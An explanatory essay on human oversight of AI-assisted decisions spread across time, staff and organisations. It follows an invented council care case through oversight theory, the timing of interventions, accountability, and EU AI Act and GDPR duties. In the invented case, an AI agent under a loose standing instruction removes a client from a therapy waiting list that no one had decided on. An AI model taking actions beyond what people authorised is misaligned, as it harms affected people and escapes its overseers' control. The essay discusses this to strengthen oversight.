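# Human oversight of AI-assisted processes spread over time, people and systems

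## How AI-assisted decisions come to be spread over time, people and systems

Human oversight of an AI system means supervising it so that someone notices and deals with its failures, either while it operates or afterwards. Researchers studied the subject in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production long before current AI. They typically had in mind an operator who watches a machine and can reach its controls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more broadly, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its operation creates a risk. They add that individuals, layers of management and organisations may share the work.

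AI systems now take part in many small steps of ordinary decisions. An AI-assisted exchange is a conversation, message or hand-off in which an AI system records, summarises, drafts, recommends or acts. A distributed process is a chain of such exchanges that runs over months, through several people or organisations and through several technical systems. The person affected by the outcome may encounter the process only at its end, long after the first conversation is gone. Whether anyone can still understand, challenge, stop or reverse the process at that point depends on what records people kept, who holds them, and who has the authority to act on them.

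### One care assessment

The following case is invented. Margaret Ellis, who is 79 and lives alone, has asked her council for help at home. On 3 February a social worker visits her and records the conversation on a work phone. When asked about washing and dressing, Mrs Ellis says she manages "on a good day, if my daughter has put everything out". An AI tool transcribes the audio. A language model summarises the transcript and fills in the assessment form, which now reads "independent with washing and dressing". That evening the social worker reads through the form, corrects a misspelt street name and adds the form to the case file. On 5 March the tool deletes the audio and the transcript, as the council's retention rule requires.

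On 20 March a panel of three managers, who have only the form to go on, refuses Mrs Ellis support. An AI agent carries out the decision under a standing instruction to notify the client and close anything still open. It sends the letter, closes the request in the finance system, and takes her off the waiting list for an occupational therapist, a step the panel had not discussed. She appeals in December.

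The story follows real practice up to the case file. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are piloting such tools. Calderdale Council's *Magic Notes Trial Privacy Notice* describes nearly the same sequence for a trial that began in January 2026. A member of staff records the meeting, the Magic Notes tool transcribes it, and an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud writes the summary and completes the form. The member of staff then copies the text into a template, checks it and loads it into Mosaic, the council's case management system.

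The panel and the agent in the story are invented. Calderdale Council states that Magic Notes makes no automated decisions about services. Agents that deal with the public with much freedom were still uncommon in mid-2026. The companies consulted for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mostly kept agents on internal work or limited customer-facing agents to a narrow script. The second half of the story therefore describes a plausible next step more than an established practice.

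An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and changing things outside itself. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent if it repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result. The transcription tool doesn't meet that test, because it produces a text and stops. The system that sent the letter does, and it was given only a goal and had to determine which entries counted as "still open". Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this a delegation of discretion as well as of action. They describe the gap between what a person asked for, what the agent planned and what it then did as a normal source of failure.

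### What each kind of spread takes from a reviewer

The December appeal goes to a council officer who had no part in the case. What she can do with it depends on the differences between a source, a record, a log and provenance. The source is the original material of an exchange, such as the audio, the full transcript or the data that the AI received. A record is what people keep of an exchange or decision, such as the assessment form, so that others can rely on it or check it later. A log is a record that a system makes automatically as events happen, such as a user opening the form at 18:52 and uploading it at 18:55. Provenance is the account of where a record came from, who or what changed it, and on what basis. From the form and the log, the officer can establish that the social worker had the text open for three minutes, but not what Mrs Ellis said about her daughter.

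When a process is spread **over time**, the source recording is the first thing to be lost. Bristol City Council tells residents that it deletes the recording once the notes exist. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes* sets a 30-day limit for recordings and transcripts, and makes staff responsible for moving the summaries they need to the case system before then. The limit is 40 days at Nottinghamshire County Council, 70 in Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice*, and up to 90 at Conwy County Borough Council. All of these periods are far shorter than nine months. Keeping the material longer would have its own drawback, since it can be sensitive. Calderdale Council lists health, family circumstances, sex life and criminal record among the data it may collect.

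By December the social worker has also left and the supplier has replaced the model that wrote the summary, so the officer cannot question the social worker or rerun the model. Agents can cause the opposite problem by persisting for too long. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that an agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish several things that people group together as "memory". A system may retain a conversation, a half-finished task or a learned skill. It may also retain authority, in the form of credentials or a permission to act that outlasts the exchange in which someone granted it. Mrs Ellis's agent may still be closing waiting-list entries in December on the instructions of a manager who changed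 jobs in April.

Information can also be lost over the course of a single run. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long job, the surrounding software may therefore replace the older part of the working history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may leave out an instruction.

The decision was **spread over participants**, and no one saw all of it. The social worker heard Mrs Ellis but did not sit on the panel, which read the form but never met her. The manager who wrote the agent's instruction had no particular client in mind, and the supplier's engineers knew the model but not the case. Some of what the sender knew was lost at each handover, the passing of a task and what is known about it from one person or system to another. Mrs Ellis was the only participant who could have spotted the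 mistake at a glance, but she was sent a letter instead of the form.

A person affected by a system is in a different kind of position from everyone else involved. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from those who delegate work to the system or operate it, because affected people bear consequences without having set anything in motion. They need their own ways to learn of a decision, challenge it and obtain a remedy. A challenge counts as contestation when it obliges someone with authority to review the decision.

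A reviewer who questions the participants one at a time may find that each of them followed the rules. Zhu and Cai point out that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. In the waiting list case, the panel had the power to refuse home care and the agent had permission to close entries, but no person ever decided that Mrs Ellis should lose her place with the occupational therapist. An officer who asks who made that decision will therefore get no answer.

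When a process is **spread over infrastructures**, different organisations hold whatever evidence survives. Conwy County Borough Council keeps the finished document in its own system, while the supplier, Beam, holds the audio and transcript until they are deleted. In the Ellis case, the model provider, the agent's supplier and the finance system may each hold further evidence. Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation's control shrinks as a process extends beyond its own systems. It can set the logging rules for every component within those systems, but across a boundary it has only the control that a contract or shared framework gives it, and on the open internet it may have none. Attribution, the practice of tracing an outcome to the agents and people who produced it, then means reconstructing events afterwards from logs that other organisations designed for other purposes.

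Access to a system's records would not be enough for oversight. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The raw communication log ran to 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also note that the evidence about such a run is divided among plans, action traces, tool calls and stored memory.

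Two records can both be intact but have nothing linking them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a complainant who has a right to challenge an action but no identifier for it. Mrs Ellis would be in this position if her letter carried a case number and the agent's supplier filed its logs by run number.

This spread also makes it harder to trace where the information in a record came from. Calderdale Council and Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council let people object during a recording. Staff then stop recording but use the part they already have, and in Calderdale they take notes by hand after that. One case file can therefore combine an AI summary of the first part of a visit with a person's own notes on the rest. Unless someone marks where one ends and the other begins, a later reader cannot tell which source a sentence came from.

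### Why a person who approves one step may have no hold on the process

Councils and suppliers commonly answer such worries by pointing to a human in the loop, but the phrase covers very different positions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish these positions by the person's causal role. When a human is in the loop, the process yields no result without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override what it produces. If nobody is in either position, the human is commonly said to be out of the loop. The same person can hold several of these positions at once, each in relation to a different step of the process.

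The social worker is in the loop for the form, because nothing enters the case file until she loads it, but she is out of the loop after that. Her approval covers one text, on one evening, for the purpose she had in mind. It does not extend to how the panel interprets the text or how the agent interprets its instruction, and she cannot reverse either. Baum and Laux go further and argue that such a person does not become an overseer merely because the process needs her click. In their view, an overseer must be prepared for the task and able to monitor and intervene, and someone who signs off outputs as routine is a component of the process.

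There is evidence that approval tends to become routine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI systems in their own work, participants commonly judged only the visible result, and some described approving commands without examining them. They paid closer attention when they thought the stakes were high. But nothing in Mrs Ellis's form would have prompted closer attention, because it was fluent and complete, and its one serious error looked like a finding. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, warns of serious consequences in social work if staff do not review such outputs properly. A passage in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Parker works, also found that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools but vary widely in their views of what "human in the loop"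 means.

The gate is still useful, although it cannot replace the rest of the oversight. On the evening of 3 February, the social worker was the only person in the chain who could compare the form with a fresh memory of the conversation, and no later check can replace that comparison once the audio is gone.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* follows a single consequential act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. If a connection between stages is missing, the path fails, however good the other stages are. In the waiting list case, the agent had permission, acted and left a trace. But the only human checkpoint came six weeks earlier, at the form, and nobody validated the result afterwards. Recovery is partial, because the council can restore a place on the list but can't make up for the months without a visit. Anyone who contests the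 decision will have to work from a file without its source.

Baum and Laux distinguish human oversight by when it happens: a person can set limits in advance, supervise in real time, or review logs periodically. In their scheme, periodic review corrects the system's future behaviour but does not change past decisions. That would not be enough for Mrs Ellis, who wants her own case reopened on appeal. Gaube and colleagues would add layers, with one person correcting single outputs, another watching for patterns across many, and a third enforcing legal duties. A colleague who compared fifty summaries with their recordings might notice that the tool tends to drop conditions such as "if my daughter has put everything out", which nobody could notice from one form.

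It helps, then, to distinguish review from control, which is the power to direct or stop a system before or while it acts. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The social worker had the information and, on paper, the authority over one document. The December officer has authority over the decision but very little information.

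### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single study follows a case like this from the first visit to the appeal, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source that support different claims. Theoretical work sets out what people must know and be able to do to count as overseers, but not how often they meet those conditions. Laws specify what organisations must record, keep and review, but don't show whether they comply. A case report proves that a failure can happen, and often shows how it happened in more detail than any statistic, but can't establish how common the failure is. Audits and field studies of AI-written notes can count errors in the settings they cover, though they seldom trace an error through to a decision months later.

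Experiments isolate causes. If researchers shorten an AI system's history and hold everything else constant, any change in its behaviour comes from the shortening. The same applies when they vary what a human reviewer sees. However, experiments rely on simplified settings. Zhu and Cai, who grade sources by the claims each can support, list live permissions, changing interfaces and incidents over long periods among the things benchmark studies miss.

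Observational studies show what people do in their own work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and remained unsure whether their corrections changed anything, even after the researchers had improved the interface. A short laboratory session could hardly have shown that this doubt lasted through a term. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and Faas and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply beyond the setting they studied.

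Technical designs and organisations' own documents need the most caution. A specification defines what a record should contain, but Zhu and Cai warn that it is not evidence of how well anyone has implemented it. Similarly, the councils' privacy notices show that Buckinghamshire Council promises deletion after 30 days and that Calderdale Council promises a human check of every summary, but they do not show how long that check takes or how often it changes the text.

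## Theories of what an overseer needs

Most theories of oversight describe one overseer who watches one system and stays in the job. The Ellis case passed from a social worker to a panel, an agent and an appeals officer, and two of the people involved had left their jobs by December. A theory helps with a process like this only if several people can meet its conditions together or one after another.

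### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that regulations and standards use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They define control as operational measures that people take before or while a system acts, to prevent a failure. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to find failures, repair them or give an organisation reasons to prevent the next one. For example, a software limit that stops the council's agent from closing waiting-list entries would be control, while a monthly audit of the entries it closed would be oversight.

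In active oversight, a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in. Passive oversight covers alerts, audits and appeals, where nobody watches continuously and people respond to whatever reaches them. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight of either kind can prevent harm only if it leads to a control. One person can therefore notice the fault and another stop the system, provided the first can reach the second in time. Mrs Ellis's appeal is passive, remedial oversight. It may reopen her case, but it comes long after the agent has acted.

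Who counts as an overseer also depends on where an organisation draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which managers can describe either as a line overseen by an inspector or as one system that includes the inspector. Similarly, the social worker oversees the transcription tool if the council draws the boundary around the tool, as it does when it promises that a human checks every summary. If the boundary includes the whole care decision, she is an early component of a process that nobody oversees.

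In either case someone must be able to detect the failure, which Manheim and Homewood treat as the precondition of all oversight. They suggest a rough measure, coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose reviewers look at 20 per cent of cases, spot half of the serious errors in them and correct 80 per cent of those they spot. They then correct 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 per cent, of all serious errors. If they had the power to correct every error they spotted, the figure would rise only to 10 per cent.

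Manheim and Homewood also consider what happens when the participants change. The safety plan for a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, and it fails when the car carries only children. They therefore ask operators to reassess their oversight whenever the use of a system changes. By the same reasoning, the council should have reassessed the social worker's check when it let an agent act on decisions based on her form.

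### Four conditions for one person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and define an effective overseer as a person who meets four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button doesn't give. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do. *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles may lose through boredom. *Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

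Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Those three conditions therefore also determine whom it would be fair to blame, because a person who lacked the power or knowledge to avert a risk was not responsible for averting it.

The definition concerns individuals. It allows two people to share responsibility if each has power, knowledge and self-control regarding the same risk, but then each is a complete overseer. For simplicity, Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility, and they say that others could adapt the definition to include it.

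The Ellis case shows why the adaptation needs care. Between them, the social worker and the panel had the knowledge and power to prevent the mistake, and we can suppose that they all paid attention and meant well. The mistake still happened, so it isn't enough for each condition to be met somewhere in the process. But hardly any large organisation could meet a standard that required one person to satisfy all four conditions from the first visit to the appeal.

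A workable version would require that, wherever the harm can still be averted, the person with the power to avert it has the relevant knowledge or can get it in time. People can pass on knowledge through a record or a conversation, and an organisation can delegate power. But each new participant has to bring their own attention and good intentions, because a conscientious social worker cannot make up for a careless panel. This version goes further than Sterz and colleagues do, but it keeps their conditions intact and lets people meet them in turn.

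Hospitals already work somewhat like this. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) analyses clinical decisions in England and Wales as the work of teams. Each admitted patient has one named, responsible consultant, while other practitioners may remain liable for their own part. Senior doctors question junior ones about the reasoning behind a recommendation, and colleagues can break a joint decision down into its parts to check it. Morgan and colleagues also report that hierarchy can make junior staff reluctant to share opinions and even facts. They draw mainly on existing literature, so their analysis describes how such teams are supposed to work more than how often they succeed. In the teams they describe, a consultant can ask the junior doctor what the patient said, whereas the three managers on the council's panel had only a form.

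Later work accepts that several people may share oversight but does not settle how. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on an expert seminar held in the summer of 2025. The participants kept the four conditions and said oversight could be distributed across people and roles, but they gave no rule for combining what those people know and can do. Gaube and colleagues fill part of this gap by distinguishing the architecture of oversight, which is its fixed set of components, from its process, which is the flow of information through which people monitor and intervene. A council could fill every role in the architecture and still have no way for a social worker's doubts to reach the panel.

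### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), largely in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to be operating the system when it acts. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

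Tracking applies to the whole system, including the people in it, so the participants can satisfy it jointly and replace one another freely. A simple test is whether changing a relevant fact would change the outcome. If Mrs Ellis had told the social worker that she always washed and dressed without help, the form would still have read "independent with washing and dressing". The process would have given the same output in both situations, so it failed to track the fact that mattered most to the panel.

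Tracing demands more of individuals, since one person must have both kinds of understanding. An engineer at the supplier may know how the model tends to fail, and the chair of the panel may accept responsibility for refusals, but they do not satisfy the condition, even together. One qualified person can, however, take over from another. A person can also satisfy the condition through past involvement. If the manager who wrote the agent's instruction understood it well, others can still trace the closed waiting-list entry to that manager in December, eight months after the change of job. That gives them someone to answer for the agent, but not someone who is supervising it now.

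### The time in which intervention is possible

An overseer can satisfy any of these accounts on paper and still be too late. Manheim and Homewood describe a "speed mismatch" in which harm arrives before a person can understand what is happening and react. The point can take the form of an inequality:

*d* + *c* + *i* < *u*

Here *d* is the time from the system's act until someone detects the problem, *c* is the time that person or a colleague needs to decide what to do, *i* is the time the intervention takes, and *u* is the time from the act until nobody can undo its effect. The figures in this table are illustrative.

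| Act | Detect (*d*) | Decide (*c*) | Intervene (*i*) | Total | Limit (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a print queue | 15 h | 30 min | 15 min | 15 h 45 min | 16 h |
| Payment in a daily batch | 5 h | 2 h | 10 min | 7 h 10 min | 6 h |
| Record on a public website | 72 h | 2 h | 5 min | 74 h 5 min | 30 min |

The agent queues the letter at 17:00, and the post leaves at 09:00 the next day. A clerk who checks the queue at 08:00 has just enough time to stop the letter, but starting at 08:30 is too late.

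In one example, a payment enters the system at 10:00 and goes to the bank at 16:00. Someone spots a mistake in the 15:00 report but needs two hours to find a second manager who can approve a hold, and by then the payment has gone. If the first reader had the authority to hold the payment and took ten minutes to decide, the hold would come before 16:00. Changing the rule about who may decide would solve the problem here without better monitoring.

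For the published record, no realistic increase in speed would help, because other websites copy it within half an hour and the complaint takes three days. The council would have to delay publication. A 24-hour hold would move the limit to 24 hours 30 minutes. A reviewer who found the error six hours into the hold, and needed the same time as before to decide and withdraw the record, would finish after 8 hours 5 minutes.

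When participants change, the first two terms tend to grow, because a successor has to read the file before noticing a problem and may need someone else's permission to act. The inequality also applies to each effect separately, so an intervention that comes in time for one effect may be too late for another.

Evidence is also available only for a limited time. The tool deleted the audio 15 days before the panel's refusal gave Mrs Ellis a reason to ask for it.

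### Who answers for a shared outcome

Dennis Thompson named the **problem of many hands** in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that official did and could have done. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which ignores what that person could know or influence, and blaming everyone equally, which ignores the differences between their contributions. In the Ellis case, his approach would mean separate judgements on the social worker's check, the panel's reliance on a single document, and the manager's loose instruction to close "anything still open".

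When an automated system fails, organisations may find it easier to blame the person who worked most closely with it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a **moral crumple zone** in her 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over it.

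The social worker is an obvious candidate. The log shows that she had the form open for three minutes, and investigators who read only the log may look no further. She bears some responsibility for the form, because she had heard the conversation and could have corrected the text. Under the test of Sterz and colleagues, she bears none for the lost place on the waiting list, because she did not know about the agent and had no power over it.

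A person without real choices may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings do not settle who deserves blame, but the result suggests that an organisation that appoints a powerless overseer may end up blaming someone who never felt in charge.

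Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) focuses on the duty to answer rather than on blame. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Sterz and colleagues borrow only the first element, the duty to explain oneself, and treat it as an influence on the overseer. They suggest that it may make people more attentive but may also discourage them from overriding a system if every override requires a written report.

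Bovens's full definition suits a changing process better than most because the actor can be an organisation. The council can answer for the decision in December even though the social worker has left. It is less certain that the appeals officer is a proper forum. She can question the panel and replace its decision, but if she has no power over the supplier or the team that chose the tool, she can correct the outcome for Mrs Ellis but cannot hold either of them to account.

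A forum also needs something to examine. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, treats the whole process as the object of review. It draws on administrative law, in which courts examine how public bodies reached their decisions. Under its framework, those responsible keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system through building the model and making decisions to later investigation. For the council, these would include records of why it bought the tool, how it tested the summaries, what the panel saw and what the agent's instruction allowed.

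**Reviewability** does not require anyone to understand the entire process while it runs. Each participant keeps part of the record, and someone who was not involved can put the parts together later. Of these accounts, it therefore works best when people leave, as long as the organisation links the records and keeps them long enough. It is also a form of oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, with the usual limit that it may not allow anyone to intervene. For example, a council could document the closure of the waiting-list entry perfectly and still have no means of preventing it.

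### The sceptical case and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) disputes the idea that a human check makes these algorithms safe. Green surveyed 41 policy documents and compared their requirements with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions the policies assign to them. They may defer to a wrong output, a tendency researchers call automation bias, or override a correct one. Green also objects that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency adopts it when it should have rejected it. When the system does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

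The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* makes a milder criticism. It calls oversight a necessary safeguard but argues that the current conception of it rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement, access to knowledge and the duties of institutions. As a result, oversight may remain an illusion of control.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes formal authority from the practical capacity to govern, and uses Chinese history to show how power can move away from the person who signs. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister in order to rule alone. No emperor could read all the papers that arrived, so a secretariat began to attach a draft reply to each one. The emperor kept the sole right to approve the drafts, but approving one took only a stroke of his red brush and rejecting it meant working through the matter again, so the drafts became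 the decisions. Earlier, under the Tang dynasty, officials who controlled the flow of documents gained power by choosing which reports reached the emperor first.

Niu argues that AI systems that retrieve, rank and draft occupy the same position. The model's phrase "independent with washing and dressing" had more influence on the outcome of Mrs Ellis's case than anything the panel added. The three managers kept their authority, but the relevant choice was made during drafting. Niu also connects this with Elish's argument, since the person who signs a draft remains liable for it.

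The historical cases explain how such a shift could happen but not how common it is today, so Niu adds a statistical test on ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Within these countries, better online public services went with fewer years in which a public database recorded any AI incident. In the main model, a rise of 0.1 in a United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, corresponds to a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size, and only six countries contribute to the model that Niu uses as a check. Niu also concedes that capable states may simply have fewer failures, which the data cannot rule out. The test offers weak support at best for the claim that digital administration hides failures, and it provides even less evidence about panels that rely on drafts.

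Defenders of oversight reply first that the evidence on human performance is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors, and others in which a better division of labour helped. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate. The result is evidence against the claim that people can never add anything, but it gives little support to oversight of a process like the council's, because a person who chooses from a good set of answers may still be relying on a faulty record of the facts.

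The design of the job can also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes giving overseers work they find meaningful and can master, arguing that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Better job design also would not have given the social worker power over the agent.

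Green's own remedy is to move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify the choice and show evidence that people can oversee the system in the way it proposes. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, takes a similar route and assumes from the start that overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows six principles from democratic theory:

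- justification
- periodical mandates
- collective decisions
- limited competence of institutions
- justiciability and accountability
- transparency

These principles constrain offices and institutions, so they can stay in force when the staff change. For the council, a periodical mandate could mean that the agent's standing instruction lapses unless someone renews it. Limited competence could mean that a decision about home care gives no person or agent the power to end a referral for occupational therapy. Either rule might have saved Mrs Ellis's place on the list even if nobody noticed the error in the form. Laux does not claim that such rules would remove all risk.

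Niu's proposals address the draft more directly. They include a record of what the system left out, a compulsory pause before important approvals, and a written counter-argument that someone must answer. Niu accepts that these measures slow the work. The Ellis case suggests why some of that delay may be unavoidable. The council already made its decisions collectively, as Laux recommends, but three managers who read the same form made the same mistake, and a fourth would have helped only by asking to see something other than the form.

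## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and reviewed

Three managers can see something other than the form only if someone has kept it. In the European Union, the main duties to keep such material come from the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025.

### Who holds each duty under the AI Act

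The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act does not apply to an English council that assesses its own residents, so suppose that Mrs Ellis lives in an EU member state and that her council works the same way.

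| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Builds the system so that it can record events automatically, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
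| Documents (Articles 11 and 18) | Keeps the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | No matching duty |
| Explanation (Articles 26 and 86) | No matching duty | Tells people that it is using the system, and explains a decision on request |

Article 12 specifies little about what a log must contain. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the logs must help people to identify risks, track the product's performance once it is on sale, and monitor its operation. These purposes concern the system as a whole, not one person's appeal. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by face. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match,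 and the people who verified the result. No such list applies to a system that assesses care needs, so the bare log of the social worker's three minutes with the form might be enough.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must deliver a system whose overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to find suitable people and to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. Neither article clearly obliges anyone to track an output after it has left the system, as the form did when it went to the panel.

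*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the law leaves a gap, because the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer does not have to implement them. Article 26 also supports a stricter reading. It leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if implementation is optional.

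It can be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. A tool that only prepares material for an assessment may not count as high-risk, unless it profiles people. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The transcription tool that caused Mrs Ellis's problem could therefore fall outside all of these duties.

Under Article 25, a council that gives an ordinary note-taking tool a new, high-risk purpose becomes the tool's provider. The original supplier must normally provide documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The council would then have to keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, even though it did not build the product.

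That documentation is meant for regulators, and Article 78 obliges them to protect any trade secrets in it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it when they need it for their work, but applicants have no right to it. Mrs Ellis could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, which would have to take her complaint into account when monitoring the market. This would not be contestation, because nobody would have to look at her case again.

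Article 86 offers Mrs Ellis more. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. It entitles Mrs Ellis to an explanation but not a new decision, and the article does not itself require the council to keep the material it would need to give that explanation.

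### Postponed dates and missing standards

In October 2026 the duties on logs, oversight and documentation did not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law. The lawmakers' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision.

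A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that installs a system in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore have until August 2030.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

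The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply the articles on logging and oversight, among others. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the technical standards for high-risk systems by the fourth quarter of 2026, and they point out that industry supplies most of the members of the committee that drafts them. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may in practice determine whether a log has to contain anything useful to an appeals officer. A provider and the suppliers of its models or tools must also agree in writing on the information and access the suppliers will give, and under the Omnibus those who breach this duty can now face fines.

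### When one organisation assesses and another decides

The GDPR already applies, and distinguishes a *controller*, which determines why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When several organisations share a process, they can try to avoid this restriction, because the one that runs the automated assessment can argue that it decides nothing and the one that decides can argue that a person made the decision.

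The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

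The Court also considered what would happen if the score were treated only as preparation for a decision. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one, because it generally did not have the information. Mrs Ellis would face the same problem if the supplier referred her to the council for an explanation and the council had only the form.

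*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court decided on 27 February 2025, arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

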